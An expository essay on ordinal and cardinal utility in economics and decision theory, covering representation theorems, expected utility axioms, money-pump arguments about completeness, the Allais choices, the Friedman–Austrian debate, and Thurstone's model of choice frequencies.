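# Cardinal and ordinal preferences: utility differences, decision errors and what rankings can predict

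## Ordinal and cardinal utility explained

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each of an agent's options, with higher numbers for the options the agent prefers. An ordinal utility function represents only the ranking of the options. A cardinal one also gives meaning to the distances between the numbers, so one can ask whether the agent prefers a to b by more than it prefers b to c. Standard consumer theory needs only the ranking. The distances matter for measuring how strongly an agent prefers something, or how much it lost by a mistake.

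A commuter can get to work by train (a), by bus (b) or on foot (c). She prefers the train to the bus, the bus to walking, and the train to walking. Those three facts make up her preference relation, the record of which of two options an agent prefers, or whether it is indifferent between them. A preference relation is complete if it covers every pair of options, so that the agent can compare any two. It is transitive if an agent that likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, also likes x at least as much as z.

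Numbers represent an agent's preferences if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when the agent likes x at least as much as y. This is possible only if the preferences are transitive and complete. If a commuter preferred train to bus, bus to walking and walking to train, her numbers would have to satisfy u(train) > u(bus) > u(walking) > u(train), which is impossible. If she could not compare the bus with walking, no numbers could represent her preferences either, because of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other.

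When the number of options is finite, completeness and transitivity are also enough to guarantee that a utility function exists. One such function scores each option by the number of options, including itself, that the agent likes no better than it. The train scores 3, the bus 2 and walking 1. Infinite sets of options need a further condition. An agent might always choose the bundle with more apples, however small the difference, and compare oranges only when the apples are equal. These preferences are complete and transitive, but no utility function represents them. The usual remedy is to assume continuity, which means that if the agent strictly prefers one option to another, small enough changes to either do not reverse the preference.

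### Which changes of the numbers make no difference

Any scores that rank train above bus and bus above walking represent the same preferences as (3, 2, 1). Both (100, 2, 1) and (100, 99, 1) do so, but the gaps between the scores differ. With (3, 2, 1), the gap between bus and train equals the gap between walking and bus. With (100, 2, 1) it is 98 times as large, and with (100, 99, 1) it is the smaller of the two.

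Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, number five successive positions on a scale of preference in three ways: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5; 1, 4, 9, 16, 25; and 1, 2, 4, 5, 7. The steps are equal in the first series, grow in the second and alternate in the third, but they argue that nothing in the agent's behaviour could favour one series over another. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, define a utility function as ordinal if it is unique up to any increasing transformation. This means that if u represents the preferences, so does every function that assigns larger numbers to larger values of u.

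Cardinal utility allows far fewer changes. One can only move the zero and change the unit, which means replacing u by αu + β with α positive, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. For example, 2u + 5 turns (3, 2, 1) into (11, 9, 7), where the two gaps are still equal, and (100, 2, 1) into (205, 9, 7), where the first gap is still 98 times the second. The β cancels out of every difference and the α multiplies all differences equally, so comparisons and ratios of gaps stay the same.

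Throughout, Δ = u(a) − u(b) denotes the utility difference between the better option, a, and the worse option, b. Strength of preference is how much an agent prefers one option to another, and several theories identify it with the utility difference. On those theories, an agent's preference for w over x is at least as strong as its preference for y over z exactly when u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z).

Ranking the gaps between utilities does not always determine the numbers as precisely as cardinal utility requires. With only three options, the utilities (100, 2, 1) and (50, 2, 1) put all the gaps in the same order, but changing the zero and unit cannot turn one set into the other. A rich enough set of options solves this problem. Suppose the bus fare can vary, and the commuter finds the fare at which she prefers the train to the bus exactly as strongly as she prefers the bus to walking. The utility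 of the bus is then halfway between those of the other two. She can find the halfway point of each half in the same way, and keep dividing the scale. Once someone has picked numbers for the top and bottom, these halfway points determine the rest as precisely as anyone likes.

### A test for meaningful claims

A claim about utility is meaningful only if its truth stays the same under every set of numbers that represents the agent equally well. Otherwise, it is a claim about the notation. Which changes to the numbers are permitted depends on the type of scale, in a classification that the psychologist Stanley Stevens published in 1946. Lenfant's *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement* explains that an ordinal scale permits any change that preserves the order of the numbers. An interval scale, which economists now call cardinal, permits a new zero and a new unit. A ratio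 scale, such as length, permits only a new unit because its zero is fixed.

| Claim | Ordinal scale | Cardinal (interval) scale | Ratio scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is better than b | meaningful | meaningful | meaningful |
| The gap from a to b exceeds the gap from b to c | not meaningful | meaningful | meaningful |
| a is twice as good as b | not meaningful | not meaningful | meaningful |

People most often misunderstand the bottom row. Cardinal utility doesn't tell us whether a is "twice as good" as b, because that ratio can change when the utilities are rescaled. For example, if the utilities are (4, 2, 1), transforming them by 2u + 5 gives (13, 9, 7), and 13 is not twice 9. We can still say that the gap from a to b is twice the gap from b to c, since this holds both before the change (2 against 1) and after it (4 against 2). But saying that Δ equals 1 is meaningless until the unit is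 fixed.

The test must be applied to the whole claim, because a quantity can pass it even when the quantities it is built from fail. Hicks and Allen built their theory of demand on the marginal rate of substitution, the amount of good Y that would just compensate an agent for losing a small unit of good X. It equals the marginal utility of X (the extra utility from a little more X) divided by the marginal utility of Y. Andreas (2010) argues in a doctoral thesis, *The Cardinalist Manifesto*, that a ratio of two utility measures presupposes a ratio scale, and that the ordinalists' most basic concept is therefore implicitly more than ordinal.

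The argument fails, as a small example shows. Let u be the quantity of X times the quantity of Y, and give the agent 2 of X and 3 of Y. The marginal utilities of X and Y are then 3 and 2, a ratio of 1.5. Squaring the utility function, which is a permitted ordinal change, raises them to 36 and 24, but their ratio is still 1.5. By the chain rule, any smooth increasing change (with a slope above zero) multiplies both marginal utilities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Andreas would be right about the marginal utility of X alone, which rose from 3 to 36.

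### Two things cardinal utility does not involve

Cardinal utility allows comparisons of utility differences within one agent, but not between agents. Suppose Ann prefers a comedy to a thriller with a utility difference of 1, and Ben prefers the thriller with a utility difference of 5. Adding their utilities puts the thriller ahead by 5 to 1, but Ann's unit is arbitrary. Multiplying her utilities by 10 changes nothing about her preferences, yet it puts the comedy ahead by 10 to 5. Adding utilities across people therefore requires the extra assumption of a common unit, which no fact about Ann's or Ben's preferences can supply. Andreas complains that economists often conflate cardinality with comparability between persons, and he counts Lionel Robbins, usually remembered as a leading ordinalist, as a cardinalist who objected only to comparisons between persons.

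A cardinal scale does not have to measure pleasure either. Baccelli and Mongin make this clear by separating ordinalism into three claims: a utility function merely represents preferences, preferences are merely a disposition to put options in order, and an observer can learn only that order from choices. Someone can accept the first claim and still think that preferences have strengths as well as an order. That person believes in cardinal utility without believing that it measures a quantity of satisfaction. Conversely, someone might hold that pleasures are real feelings which a person can rank but not measure.

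### Choice probability and error

The claim that choices reveal only an order is plausible for a single choice. An agent that chooses a over b shows at most that it does not rank b above a. The choice does not show how much the agent prefers a, if it does.

Repeated choices add a further kind of data, the choice probability P(a,b), which is the long-run frequency with which an agent offered a and b takes a. If the commuter takes the train on 90 mornings out of 100 when both the train and the bus are running, the natural estimate of P(a,b) is 0.9. Baccelli and Mongin attribute this reading to the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Duncan Luce, who located the randomness in the act of choosing. On a rival reading, the randomness is in the factors that determine the choice, including preferences.

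An error is a choice of the option with the lower utility, judged by the utility function that an observer attributes to the agent. If the observer credits the commuter with a settled preference for the train, her ten bus rides are errors and her error rate is 10 percent. If the observer thinks that she prefers the bus and takes the train out of habit, the other ninety rides are the errors. An observer who supposes that her ranking changes with her mood may find no errors at all. The hundred mornings are the same in each case, so behaviour alone does not determine an error rate. Some attributions are easier to defend than others. For example, an experimenter who pays subjects in cash can fairly safely assume that they prefer five dollars to four.

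Given an attribution, the ranking alone determines whether a choice was an error, so no increasing transformation of the numbers can turn an error into a correct choice. The size of the loss, however, depends on Δ. With (3, 2, 1), the commuter loses as much utility by taking the bus instead of the train as by walking instead of taking the bus. With (100, 2, 1), the first error loses her 98 times as much as the second. Anyone who thinks that agents avoid large losses more reliably than small ones will expect different behaviour in the two cases. A strict ordinalist treats them as the same case because the ranking is the same.

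### From measurable satisfaction to rankings and back

Economists treated utility as a magnitude before they worked with rankings. Jevons (1871), in *The Theory of Political Economy*, made maximising pleasure the problem of economics, and he took from Jeremy Bentham the view that a pleasure has a magnitude, which depends on its intensity and duration, among other things. In the preface to the second edition, he conceded priority to Hermann Heinrich Gossen, whose neglected book of 1854 had already measured utility by the quantity of pleasure. Jevons had no instrument for measuring pleasure. He admitted, in a passage quoted in *Economic essays*, that a unit of pleasure "is difficult even to conceive", and he proposed to estimate feelings from their effects on buying, lending and working. Francis Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), also considered data without numbers, such as the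 observation that some conditions bring more pleasure than others, but according to Hicks and Allen he still took utility to be measurable in principle. Histories usually call this generation cardinalist, but Moscati, in *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists?*, objects that Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras understood measurement as finding how many times a unit goes into a quantity. They wanted to measure ratios of utility, which requires a ratio scale, and took little interest in ranking utility differences.

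Vilfredo Pareto broke with measurable utility in the first decade of the twentieth century. As Hicks and Allen put it, he established that observable conduct lets one construct a scale of preferences but does not lead from that scale to any particular utility function. They then rebuilt the theory of demand without such a function. In place of diminishing marginal utility, they assumed that the more Y an agent has already accepted in exchange for X, the more Y it takes to make up for the next unit of X lost. Moscati argues in *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis during the Ordinal Revolution* that cardinal utility in the present sense developed within this same movement. Pareto had briefly considered whether a consumer can tell which of two changes, from x to w or from z to y, brings the greater gain in satisfaction, but dismissed such comparisons as too imprecise for science.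 Oskar Lange took up the remark in 1934 with a faulty proof. Roy Allen, Hicks's co-author, objected that no act of choice could express such a comparison, which left only introspection or asking people. Franz Alt supplied proper axioms in 1936. Paul Samuelson then gave the term "cardinal utility" its modern definition, and Herfeld notes in *What We Learn and Do Not Learn from Ivan Moscati's Historical Account* that the usage settled only after 1940, while ordinal utility still dominated the theory of demand. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived a cardinal utility function from preferences over gambles, and economists spent the next decade arguing about what it measured.

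## Whether consistent preferences must be cardinal

A commuter's consistent ranking of train, bus and walking gives her only an ordinal utility function. To derive a cardinal one, an observer has to ask her about more than these three sure options. Theorists have found three kinds of question, any one of which is enough: which gambles she prefers, which improvements she thinks are larger, and which bundles of separate goods she would rather have. Each works only if her answers satisfy certain axioms. Whether a rational agent must have cardinal utility therefore depends on whether rationality requires satisfying those axioms.

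### A scale built from gambles

A gamble is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, as Thornley (2023) states it in *There are no coherence theorems*, is that an agent's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness and transitivity, which even an ordinal utility function requires, must now hold for gambles too. The theorem adds two axioms about any gambles X, Y and Z:

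- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance p of Y (and otherwise Z), for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

The scale comes from repeatedly asking the commuter to choose between the bus for certain and a gamble that gives her the train with probability p and otherwise leaves her to walk, with a different p each time. If p is close to 1 she takes the gamble, and if p is close to 0 she takes the bus. The axioms guarantee exactly one value in between at which she is indifferent. If that value is 0.7, the bus has a utility of 0.7 on a scale where the train is 1 and walking is 0.

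Independence makes this number useful for predicting other choices. For example, a coin flip might decide whether she takes the bus or walks. Since the bus is exactly as good to her as a 0.7 chance of the train, we can replace the bus with that chance without changing how much she likes the gamble. She then has a 0.35 chance of the train and otherwise walks. Any gamble, however complicated, reduces in this way to a single chance of the train, and she prefers the gamble with the larger chance. That chance is the gamble's expected utility, here 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35.

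Suppose that another index v also ranks all her gambles by its average. Her indifference requires v(bus) = 0.7 v(train) + 0.3 v(walking), so the values of v for the train and for walking fix its value for the bus. With more options, the same reasoning gives v = αu + β, where β is v(walking) and α is v(train) − v(walking), which is positive because she prefers the train. So v can differ from u only in its zero and unit. The scores (3, 2, 1), (100, 2, 1) and (100, 99, 1), which an ordinalist treats as equivalent, require p to be 1/2, 1/99 and 98/99 respectively, so none of them fits a commuter whose p is 0.7.

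The agent must therefore be able to make fine comparisons between gambles with known chances. Without continuity, there may be no gamble between the best and worst outcomes that she likes exactly as much as the middle one. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death for the second bar. No chance p below 1 of getting two bars rather than death makes her indifferent between the gamble and one bar for sure, and p = 1 would give one bar the same utility as two. Without independence, there may be a p that makes her indifferent, but it can fail to predict her next choice, because replacing a sure outcome with a gamble she likes equally may change how much she likes a larger gamble that contains it.

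Assuming that people know the chances is demanding too. Suppes doubted that the probabilities in people's heads match the ones an experimenter announces. Following a sketch by Frank Ramsey, he and the philosopher Donald Davidson looked for an event that people would treat as even odds, so that they would not care which of two prizes they got if it happened and which if it didn't. Baccelli and Mongin recount that such an event was hard to find, because subjects favoured one side of a fair coin over the other, and odd or even numbers on a die. The experimenters eventually used a die marked with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ. They obtained utilities for some subjects over sums of a few cents, but the data did not settle whether the subjects maximised expected utility.

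### Comparing improvements directly

In Alt's 1936 axioms, the agent compares changes instead of gambles, judging whether moving from x to w is a bigger improvement than moving from z to y. To yield a utility function, these judgements must be complete and transitive. They must also reverse, so that if moving from x to w is the bigger improvement, moving from w back to x is a bigger loss than moving from y back to z. Finally, they must add up. If the steps from a to b and from b to c match the steps from d to e and from e to f respectively, the change from a to c must match the change from d to f. With a rich enough set of options, the result is a utility function whose differences match the agent's judgements and which is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

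Differences in preference may not add up when the options differ only slightly. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who likes her coffee sweet and cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. If she goes by taste alone, two lumps are no better than one and three are no better than two, yet three are better than one, so no numbers can represent her preferences.

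Alt's axioms do not specify how an observer could learn of such judgements without asking. Suppes and Muriel Winet proposed three ways in 1955, as Baccelli and Mongin describe. An agent that owns x and z might pay more to replace x with w than to replace z with y, work longer for the first swap, or choose it when only one is possible. In their example, a housewife with a toaster and a waxer chooses between trading the toaster for a waffle iron and trading the waxer for a blender. Their theorem did not match the example well because it dealt with the absolute size of differences, which would make the housewife indifferent between moving up her scale and moving down it by the same amount. Suppes's later axioms corrected this.

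### Adding up separate goods

Gerard Debreu's 1960 paper derived cardinal utility from choice probabilities, and it also showed that ordinary choices among bundles of goods can be enough to determine cardinal utility. The agent's preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and at least three components of the bundle must matter to it. Its preferences over any set of components must also not depend on the fixed levels of the others. With three components, the sum u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + u₃(x₃) then represents its preferences, and only the common unit and the zero of each part are arbitrary.

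Suppose the commuter is choosing between journeys that differ in length, fare and crowding. At a given fare, she is indifferent between 20 minutes in a packed carriage and 35 minutes in a half-empty one, and also between 35 minutes packed and 45 minutes half-empty. The extra space makes up for 15 more minutes in the first case and 10 in the second. Lengthening the journey from 20 to 35 minutes therefore lowers her utility by exactly as much as lengthening it from 35 to 45. Finding more such indifferences marks off equal steps in utility along the whole scale of journey times, although she never compares two utility differences or considers a gamble.

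This fails when the components interact. If a diner prefers white wine with fish and red with beef, her ranking of wines depends on the food, so no sum of a utility for wine and a utility for food can represent her preferences. The number of components also matters. With only journey length and crowding, Debreu's condition would require little more than that a passenger prefer shorter journeys however crowded the train, which nearly everyone does. This is too weak, so the two-component case needs an extra axiom. Adding the fare as a third component makes the condition much stronger, because the passenger's trade-off between length and crowding must then be the same at every fare.

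A bet on a horse race is also a bundle, whose components are the payoffs for each horse winning. *Cardinal Coordinate Independence for Expected Utility* (Wakker 1984) uses this fact to derive strength of preference from betting choices, without any stated probabilities. Suppose a bettor prefers a bet that pays $100 if Comet wins and nothing if Dart wins to one that pays $50 if Comet wins and $40 if Dart wins. Then both Comet payoffs go up by $50, and she switches to the second bet. The Dart payoffs have not changed, so having $100 rather than $50 must matter more to her than having $150 rather than $100.

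Wakker proved that a continuous, complete and transitive ranking of bets fits expected utility exactly when these comparisons never contradict each other, whichever horse is used to make them. If at least two horses matter to the bettor, her utility for money is cardinal. If she is certain that Comet will win, only that horse matters, and her bets reveal only how she ranks sums of money.

### Money pumps and incomplete preferences

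These theorems prove that an agent has a cardinal scale if it satisfies the axioms, but not that a rational agent must satisfy them. The usual argument for that further claim is the money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free.

Gustafsson opens with an academic who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 and could also become an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. The dean charges him $20 for each change to a contract he likes better, and after three changes he is back where he started, $60 poorer. An academic who knew about all three offers in advance would stop after the first change, as an assistant professor. But the dean can still get money from him with a different sequence of offers. She first offers to let him keep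 the full professorship for a small fee and end the negotiation there. If he refuses, she will offer the associate post, and if he refuses that, the assistant post. He knows he would accept the assistant post at the last step, so he would take the associate post at the step before. His choice at the start is therefore between a full professorship less the fee and an associate professorship, and he pays the fee because he prefers the full professorship.

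That is a strong argument against cycles, but an agent can avoid cycles and still have no utility function, because it may have no preference between some of its options. Thornley contrasts this with indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither if a dollar comes with the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and it violates completeness.

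Gaps in preferences make a cardinal scale less precise even when they do not eliminate it. Suppose that the commuter keeps the bus when the chance of the train is below 0.4, gambles when it is above 0.6, and has no preference in between. Any utility for the bus from 0.4 to 0.6 fits her preferences, so they do not determine whether the bus is closer in utility to the train or to walking. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that expected-utility theory still holds in roughly this form without completeness, with a utility function that respects the agent's strict preferences but is no longer unique.

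The simple money pump is a weak way to rule out gaps. The owner of the egg might swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the egg less a dollar, but nothing forces her to make both trades. Gustafsson therefore builds a sequence that does force her. Someone offers to leave her alone with the egg for $1. If she refuses, the price will go up to $2. If she refuses again, she can have the album in exchange for the egg, and after that the album in exchange for the egg and a dollar. She could refuse every offer and keep the egg for free.

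The argument works backwards from the last offer. If she reached it, she might pay a dollar for an album that had just been free, while refusing would bring her nothing she prefers to the album. It is therefore safer to take the album when it is free. Knowing this, she might either pay at the $2 stage or wait for the album. Refusing to pay $1 therefore exposes her to paying $2, again with no prospect of anything she prefers, so she pays the $1.

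Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. An owner who follows it will not pay for the album after refusing it for free, and will not pay $2 after refusing to pay $1. She ends up with the egg or the album without paying anything. Thornley argues that if an agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance and reasons backwards, the policy protects it from every money pump used to argue for completeness and never makes it choose against a preference.

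Gustafsson rejects policies of this sort because he holds that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still get, so the options she has refused don't matter. This principle is persuasive against someone who sticks to a plan she now prefers to abandon, but much less so against the owner of the egg, who has no such preference. Her preferences leave the choice open, and it is hard to see why she may not settle it by remembering what she refused.

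Some critics reply that the policy gradually completes her preferences. Once she has given up the egg for the album, she will never take the egg minus a dollar, just as if she had valued the album at least as highly as the egg. An observer who could not see her memory might conclude that her preferences were complete. But a different order of offers would have produced different apparent preferences, so the observer could not have written down the utility function beforehand.

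Thornley disputed a claim common in AI safety, that "coherence theorems" show that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose strategies that are worse, by its own preferences, than others available to it. He found that none of the theorems cited for this claim establishes it. Such strategies do not appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Dutch book arguments, which concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does connect expected utility with avoiding such strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

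A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow, since the phrase can cover any result of the form "if you avoid this kind of self-defeating behaviour, you have that kind of consistency". Another commenter supplied a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and never loses money on a round trip. Then if it would pay to move from world A to world B and from B to C, it must demand payment to move from C back to A. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. The commenter had already conceded that the theorem assumed completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. By the end, the two largely agreed about the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

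### The Allais choices and independence

The best-known evidence against independence comes from two choices that Maurice Allais devised. In the first, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. In the second, they choose between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first and the chance of $5 million in the second.

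No utilities fit both choices. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first choice requires u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.89 u($1m), which simplifies to 0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m). The second requires the reverse inequality. Expected utility therefore has a problem as a description of how people choose, although noise in their choices might account for part of the pattern. Whether the choices are also irrational is a separate question, and Gustafsson argues that they are.

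His argument is easiest to see if the 10 percent chance of $5 million comes in two stages. A ticket gives an 11 percent chance of reaching a second round, which gives a 10 in 11 chance of the $5 million. Suppose that anyone who reaches the second round is offered $1 million for certain instead, and that the ticket holder would prefer it. Because she knows she would accept the swap, her ticket is in effect an 11 percent chance of $1 million, which she likes less than the original gamble. She will therefore pay a little in advance for a ticket without the swap, although she could have the same gamble for free by refusing the swap.

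A firm plan would also save her money, but it would require a greater sacrifice from her than from the owner of the egg, because she would have to turn down a certain million that she prefers at that moment. She might instead say that ending up with nothing is worse if she has passed up a certain million. Treating these as two outcomes, where the theory had one, removes the contradiction. Gustafsson allows such distinctions only where it is rational to care about them, because without a limit any behaviour would satisfy the axioms.

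The case for independence is therefore better than the case for completeness, but it relies partly on completeness. The two-stage argument shows only that someone who prefers X to Y should not prefer the gamble containing Y to the one containing X. The theorem requires a preference for the gamble containing X, and Gustafsson assumes completeness and transitivity to establish that. His argument for full transitivity also assumes completeness. For continuity he claims only something close to a money pump, in which someone who will take no risk of death for a second candy bar will also pay a fixed sum to remove a risk of death, however small the risk. That does not look obviously irrational. If Thornley is right about completeness, the money pumps rule out only cycles and the plainest violations of independence, which is much less than a cardinal scale requires.

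### What the index inside the formula measures

Ordinalists answer that even if an agent satisfies all four axioms, its preferences over gambles are an ordering like any other. If expected utility represents that ordering, so does its square (when utilities are positive) or any other increasing transformation of the whole formula. William Baumol called the result "the cardinal utility which is ordinal".

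The commuter's case shows why this matters. Her utilities were 1 for the train, 0.7 for the bus and 0 for walking, so the bus looks closer to the train. If we raise 10 to the power of each gamble's expected utility, the ranking of gambles stays the same, but we now raise each outcome's new score to the power of its probability and multiply the results. The new scores are 10 for the train, about 5.01 for the bus and 1 for walking, so the bus looks closer to walking. She makes exactly the same choices in both cases, so we cannot tell from them whether to average or to multiply.

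Baccelli and Mongin therefore call the von Neumann–Morgenstern index relatively cardinal. Once the averaging formula is required, only the index's zero and unit can be chosen freely. In their view, both sides in the post-war debate often missed this. Some economists thought the index was cardinal without qualification. Others called it ordinal and overlooked that the averaging formula rules out most increasing transformations of the index itself.

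If an agent prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of x or y, then u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z). In the classic argument, which Baccelli and Mongin credit to Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, these differences describe attitudes to risk, because the axioms concern only preferences among gambles. Inferring that the agent prefers w to x more strongly than y to z would take a further axiom connecting the differences to strength of preference. The commuter may have demanded a 0.7 chance of the train because she likes the bus nearly as much, or because she hates uncertainty in the morning. Daniel Ellsberg drew a similar distinction in 1954 between the new index and the measurable satisfaction of Jevons's generation; different procedures measure the two, and the results need not agree.

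Rank-dependent theory, which John Quiggin introduced in 1982, allows for that second explanation. It applies a weighting function w to the chance of doing at least as well as a given prize. In a gamble with two prizes, where p is the chance of the better one, the better prize gets weight w(p) and the worse one gets 1 − w(p). If w(p) = p², the commuter's indifference at 0.7 gives the bus a utility of 0.49, just below the midpoint, whereas expected utility theory gives 0.7, which is above it. Choices among gambles with three prizes can distinguish the two theories, because if an agent always satisfies independence, the only weighting that fits its choices is w(p) = p.

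People who make the Allais choices violate independence, but rank-dependent theory still gives them a cardinal utility. With the same weighting and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, the certain $1 million scores 1 and the alternative scores 0.9901. In the other pair, the chance of $1 million scores 0.0121 and the chance of $5 million scores 0.02. The theory therefore predicts both common choices, so violating independence does not show that someone has only a ranking.

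### Friedman and the Austrians

The economist David Friedman has argued about this for years with economists of the Austrian school, the tradition running from Carl Menger to Murray Rothbard. In a comment reprinted by Econlib (2015), he told David Henderson that von Neumann had made utility cardinal long ago. Henderson doubted this because he thought his teachers at UCLA would have known, and Robert Murphy referred him to Baumol.

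Murphy set out the Austrian case in Mises Wire's *Why Austrians Stress Ordinal Utility*. He holds that saying John gets more utility from vanilla than from chocolate means only that John would choose vanilla. He argues that you can sensibly rank your friends, but not claim that one friendship is 38 percent larger than another. He treats von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as a statement about how we can model people. One could equally prove that someone who always takes the larger sum in notes and coins acts "as if" a penny were worth one unit of utility and a dime ten, but that would not show that such units exist.

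Friedman's *In Defense of Cardinal Utility* (2022) proposes testing the strength of John's ice cream preferences by finding how much he must be paid to eat chocolate instead of vanilla, and then how much to eat pistachio instead of chocolate. If the first payment is larger, that is evidence that he prefers vanilla to chocolate more strongly than he prefers chocolate to pistachio. Friedman argues that the comparison must be meaningful, because there could be no evidence for a meaningless claim. Friedman admits that the test would mislead if the flavour changed what money was worth to John. The payments record ordinary choices among bundles of ice cream and money, and they measure differences in utility only if the two goods contribute to it separately, which is Debreu's condition again. Friedman has shown that the comparison can be meaningful, but only under an assumption that a strict ordinalist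 need not accept.

Friedman answers Murphy's other arguments better. Murphy had said that a scale with an arbitrary zero and unit cannot describe a real magnitude, and that temperature is different because it has an absolute zero and tracks the motion of molecules. Friedman replies that one can do physics in Fahrenheit, and that the choice between feet and metres is also arbitrary, though nobody doubts that length is real. Murphy also objected that people violate the axioms. Friedman answers that an imperfect guide to choice under uncertainty is better than ordinal utility, which offers none. This is slightly overstated, because a ranking of prizes does predict that people will want better chances of the better prizes. But it gives no prediction when a gamble is better in one respect and worse in another.

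Murphy discusses an objection from Friedman in a footnote. John ranks vanilla first, chocolate second and pistachio third, and Friedman asked whether he must at least prefer vanilla to pistachio by more than he prefers vanilla to chocolate. Murphy called the objection excellent but asked what magnitude was supposed to be greater. An ordinalist can agree with Friedman, because any numbers that preserve John's ranking make the gap from vanilla to pistachio larger than the gap from vanilla to chocolate, which it contains. The claim is therefore meaningful on an ordinal scale, and for the same reason it doesn't support cardinal utility.

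A reader's comment on *Three Oldies But Goodies on Utility Theory* (2016) quotes Murphy as having "backed down somewhat" after noticing that climate economists use a pure discount rate, which compares a unit of utility today with one next year. Econlib's *Murray Rothbard in the Financial Times* objects that Rothbard, also an Austrian economist, kept speaking of marginal utility while insisting that utility is only a ranking, which has no increments.

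### Whether choices can reveal strength of preference

Baccelli and Mongin take a position between these camps. They agree with the ordinalists that a utility function merely represents preferences, but they deny that preferences are only rankings and that choices can reveal only rankings. They judge each way of measuring utility differences by whether it rests on real choices and whether its axioms concern strength of preference. Choices among gambles meet only the first criterion. They argue that swaps such as the housewife's meet both.

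One objection is that some of these swaps are for the worse, so nobody would make them unless told to. Baccelli and Mongin reply that economists accept the results of experiments on gambles, which also put people in artificial situations. The reversal axiom also lets an observer learn about losses from the corresponding gains. Baccelli and Mongin concede that the differences are again only relatively cardinal, since ratios could represent the same comparisons. They think this doesn't matter, because numbers can represent strength of preference without being unique in every format.

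They also think that swaps avoid the assumption that spoils the method of bribes, namely that the goods contribute separately, but swaps seem to need it too. If the housewife trades her toaster for the waffle iron, she ends up with a waffle iron and a waxer. If she trades the waxer for the blender, she has a toaster and a blender. An ordinalist can describe her decision as a choice between those two pairs. It shows which improvement she values more only if an appliance's value to her doesn't depend on what else she owns, and a blender may well be worth more to her if she has kept her toaster.

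## Measuring utility differences by choice frequencies

The housewife trades her appliances once, so an ordinalist can always describe the trade as a choice between two pairs. Repeated choices give more evidence. Suppose the commuter takes the train rather than the bus on 73 mornings out of 100. When no trains are running, she takes the bus rather than walking on 88 mornings out of 100. A fixed ranking of train, bus and walking does not explain why the second number is larger. A natural explanation is that she prefers the bus to walking by more than she prefers the train to the bus.

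This reasoning comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, which Gustav Fechner founded in the nineteenth century. Someone who compares two similar weights many times will sometimes call the lighter one heavier, but less often the further apart the two weights feel. Psychologists turned this around and used the frequency of each judgement to measure how far apart the sensations are. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, applied the method to utility. They define a utility function as one for which, given any four options,

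P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

Davidson and Marschak mention other ways to treat people who choose a today and b tomorrow, such as calling one of the choices a mistake or arguing that the options were not the same on both days. A theorist could also count every such reversal as indifference, but they expected this to make people indifferent between almost everything. Working with frequencies uses the inconsistency as data, but it requires the agent to take one of the two options every time, so that P(a,b) + P(b,a) = 1. Experimenters get this by forcing a choice, and Davidson and Marschak report that all their subjects were "docile".

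### Thurstone's normal errors

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, turned Fechner's idea into a model that also covers things with no physical measure, such as the quality of handwriting. Each specimen produces a reaction in the judge that fluctuates from one occasion to the next around a typical value, S, which is the specimen's place on the scale. The judge prefers whichever specimen produces the higher reaction at that moment. If the reactions to two specimens vary normally, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation r, then the difference between them is normal too, and

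S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here x₁₂ is the observed frequency converted to standard deviations, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 98 percent becomes about 2.05.

This equation has too many unknowns to be useful if every pair of specimens can have its own correlation. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, the correlations are zero and all the standard deviations are equal. With that common standard deviation as the unit, the equation becomes S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 x₁₂. A specimen that wins 84 percent of its comparisons with another is then 1.41 units better, and one that wins 98 percent is about 2.90 units better.

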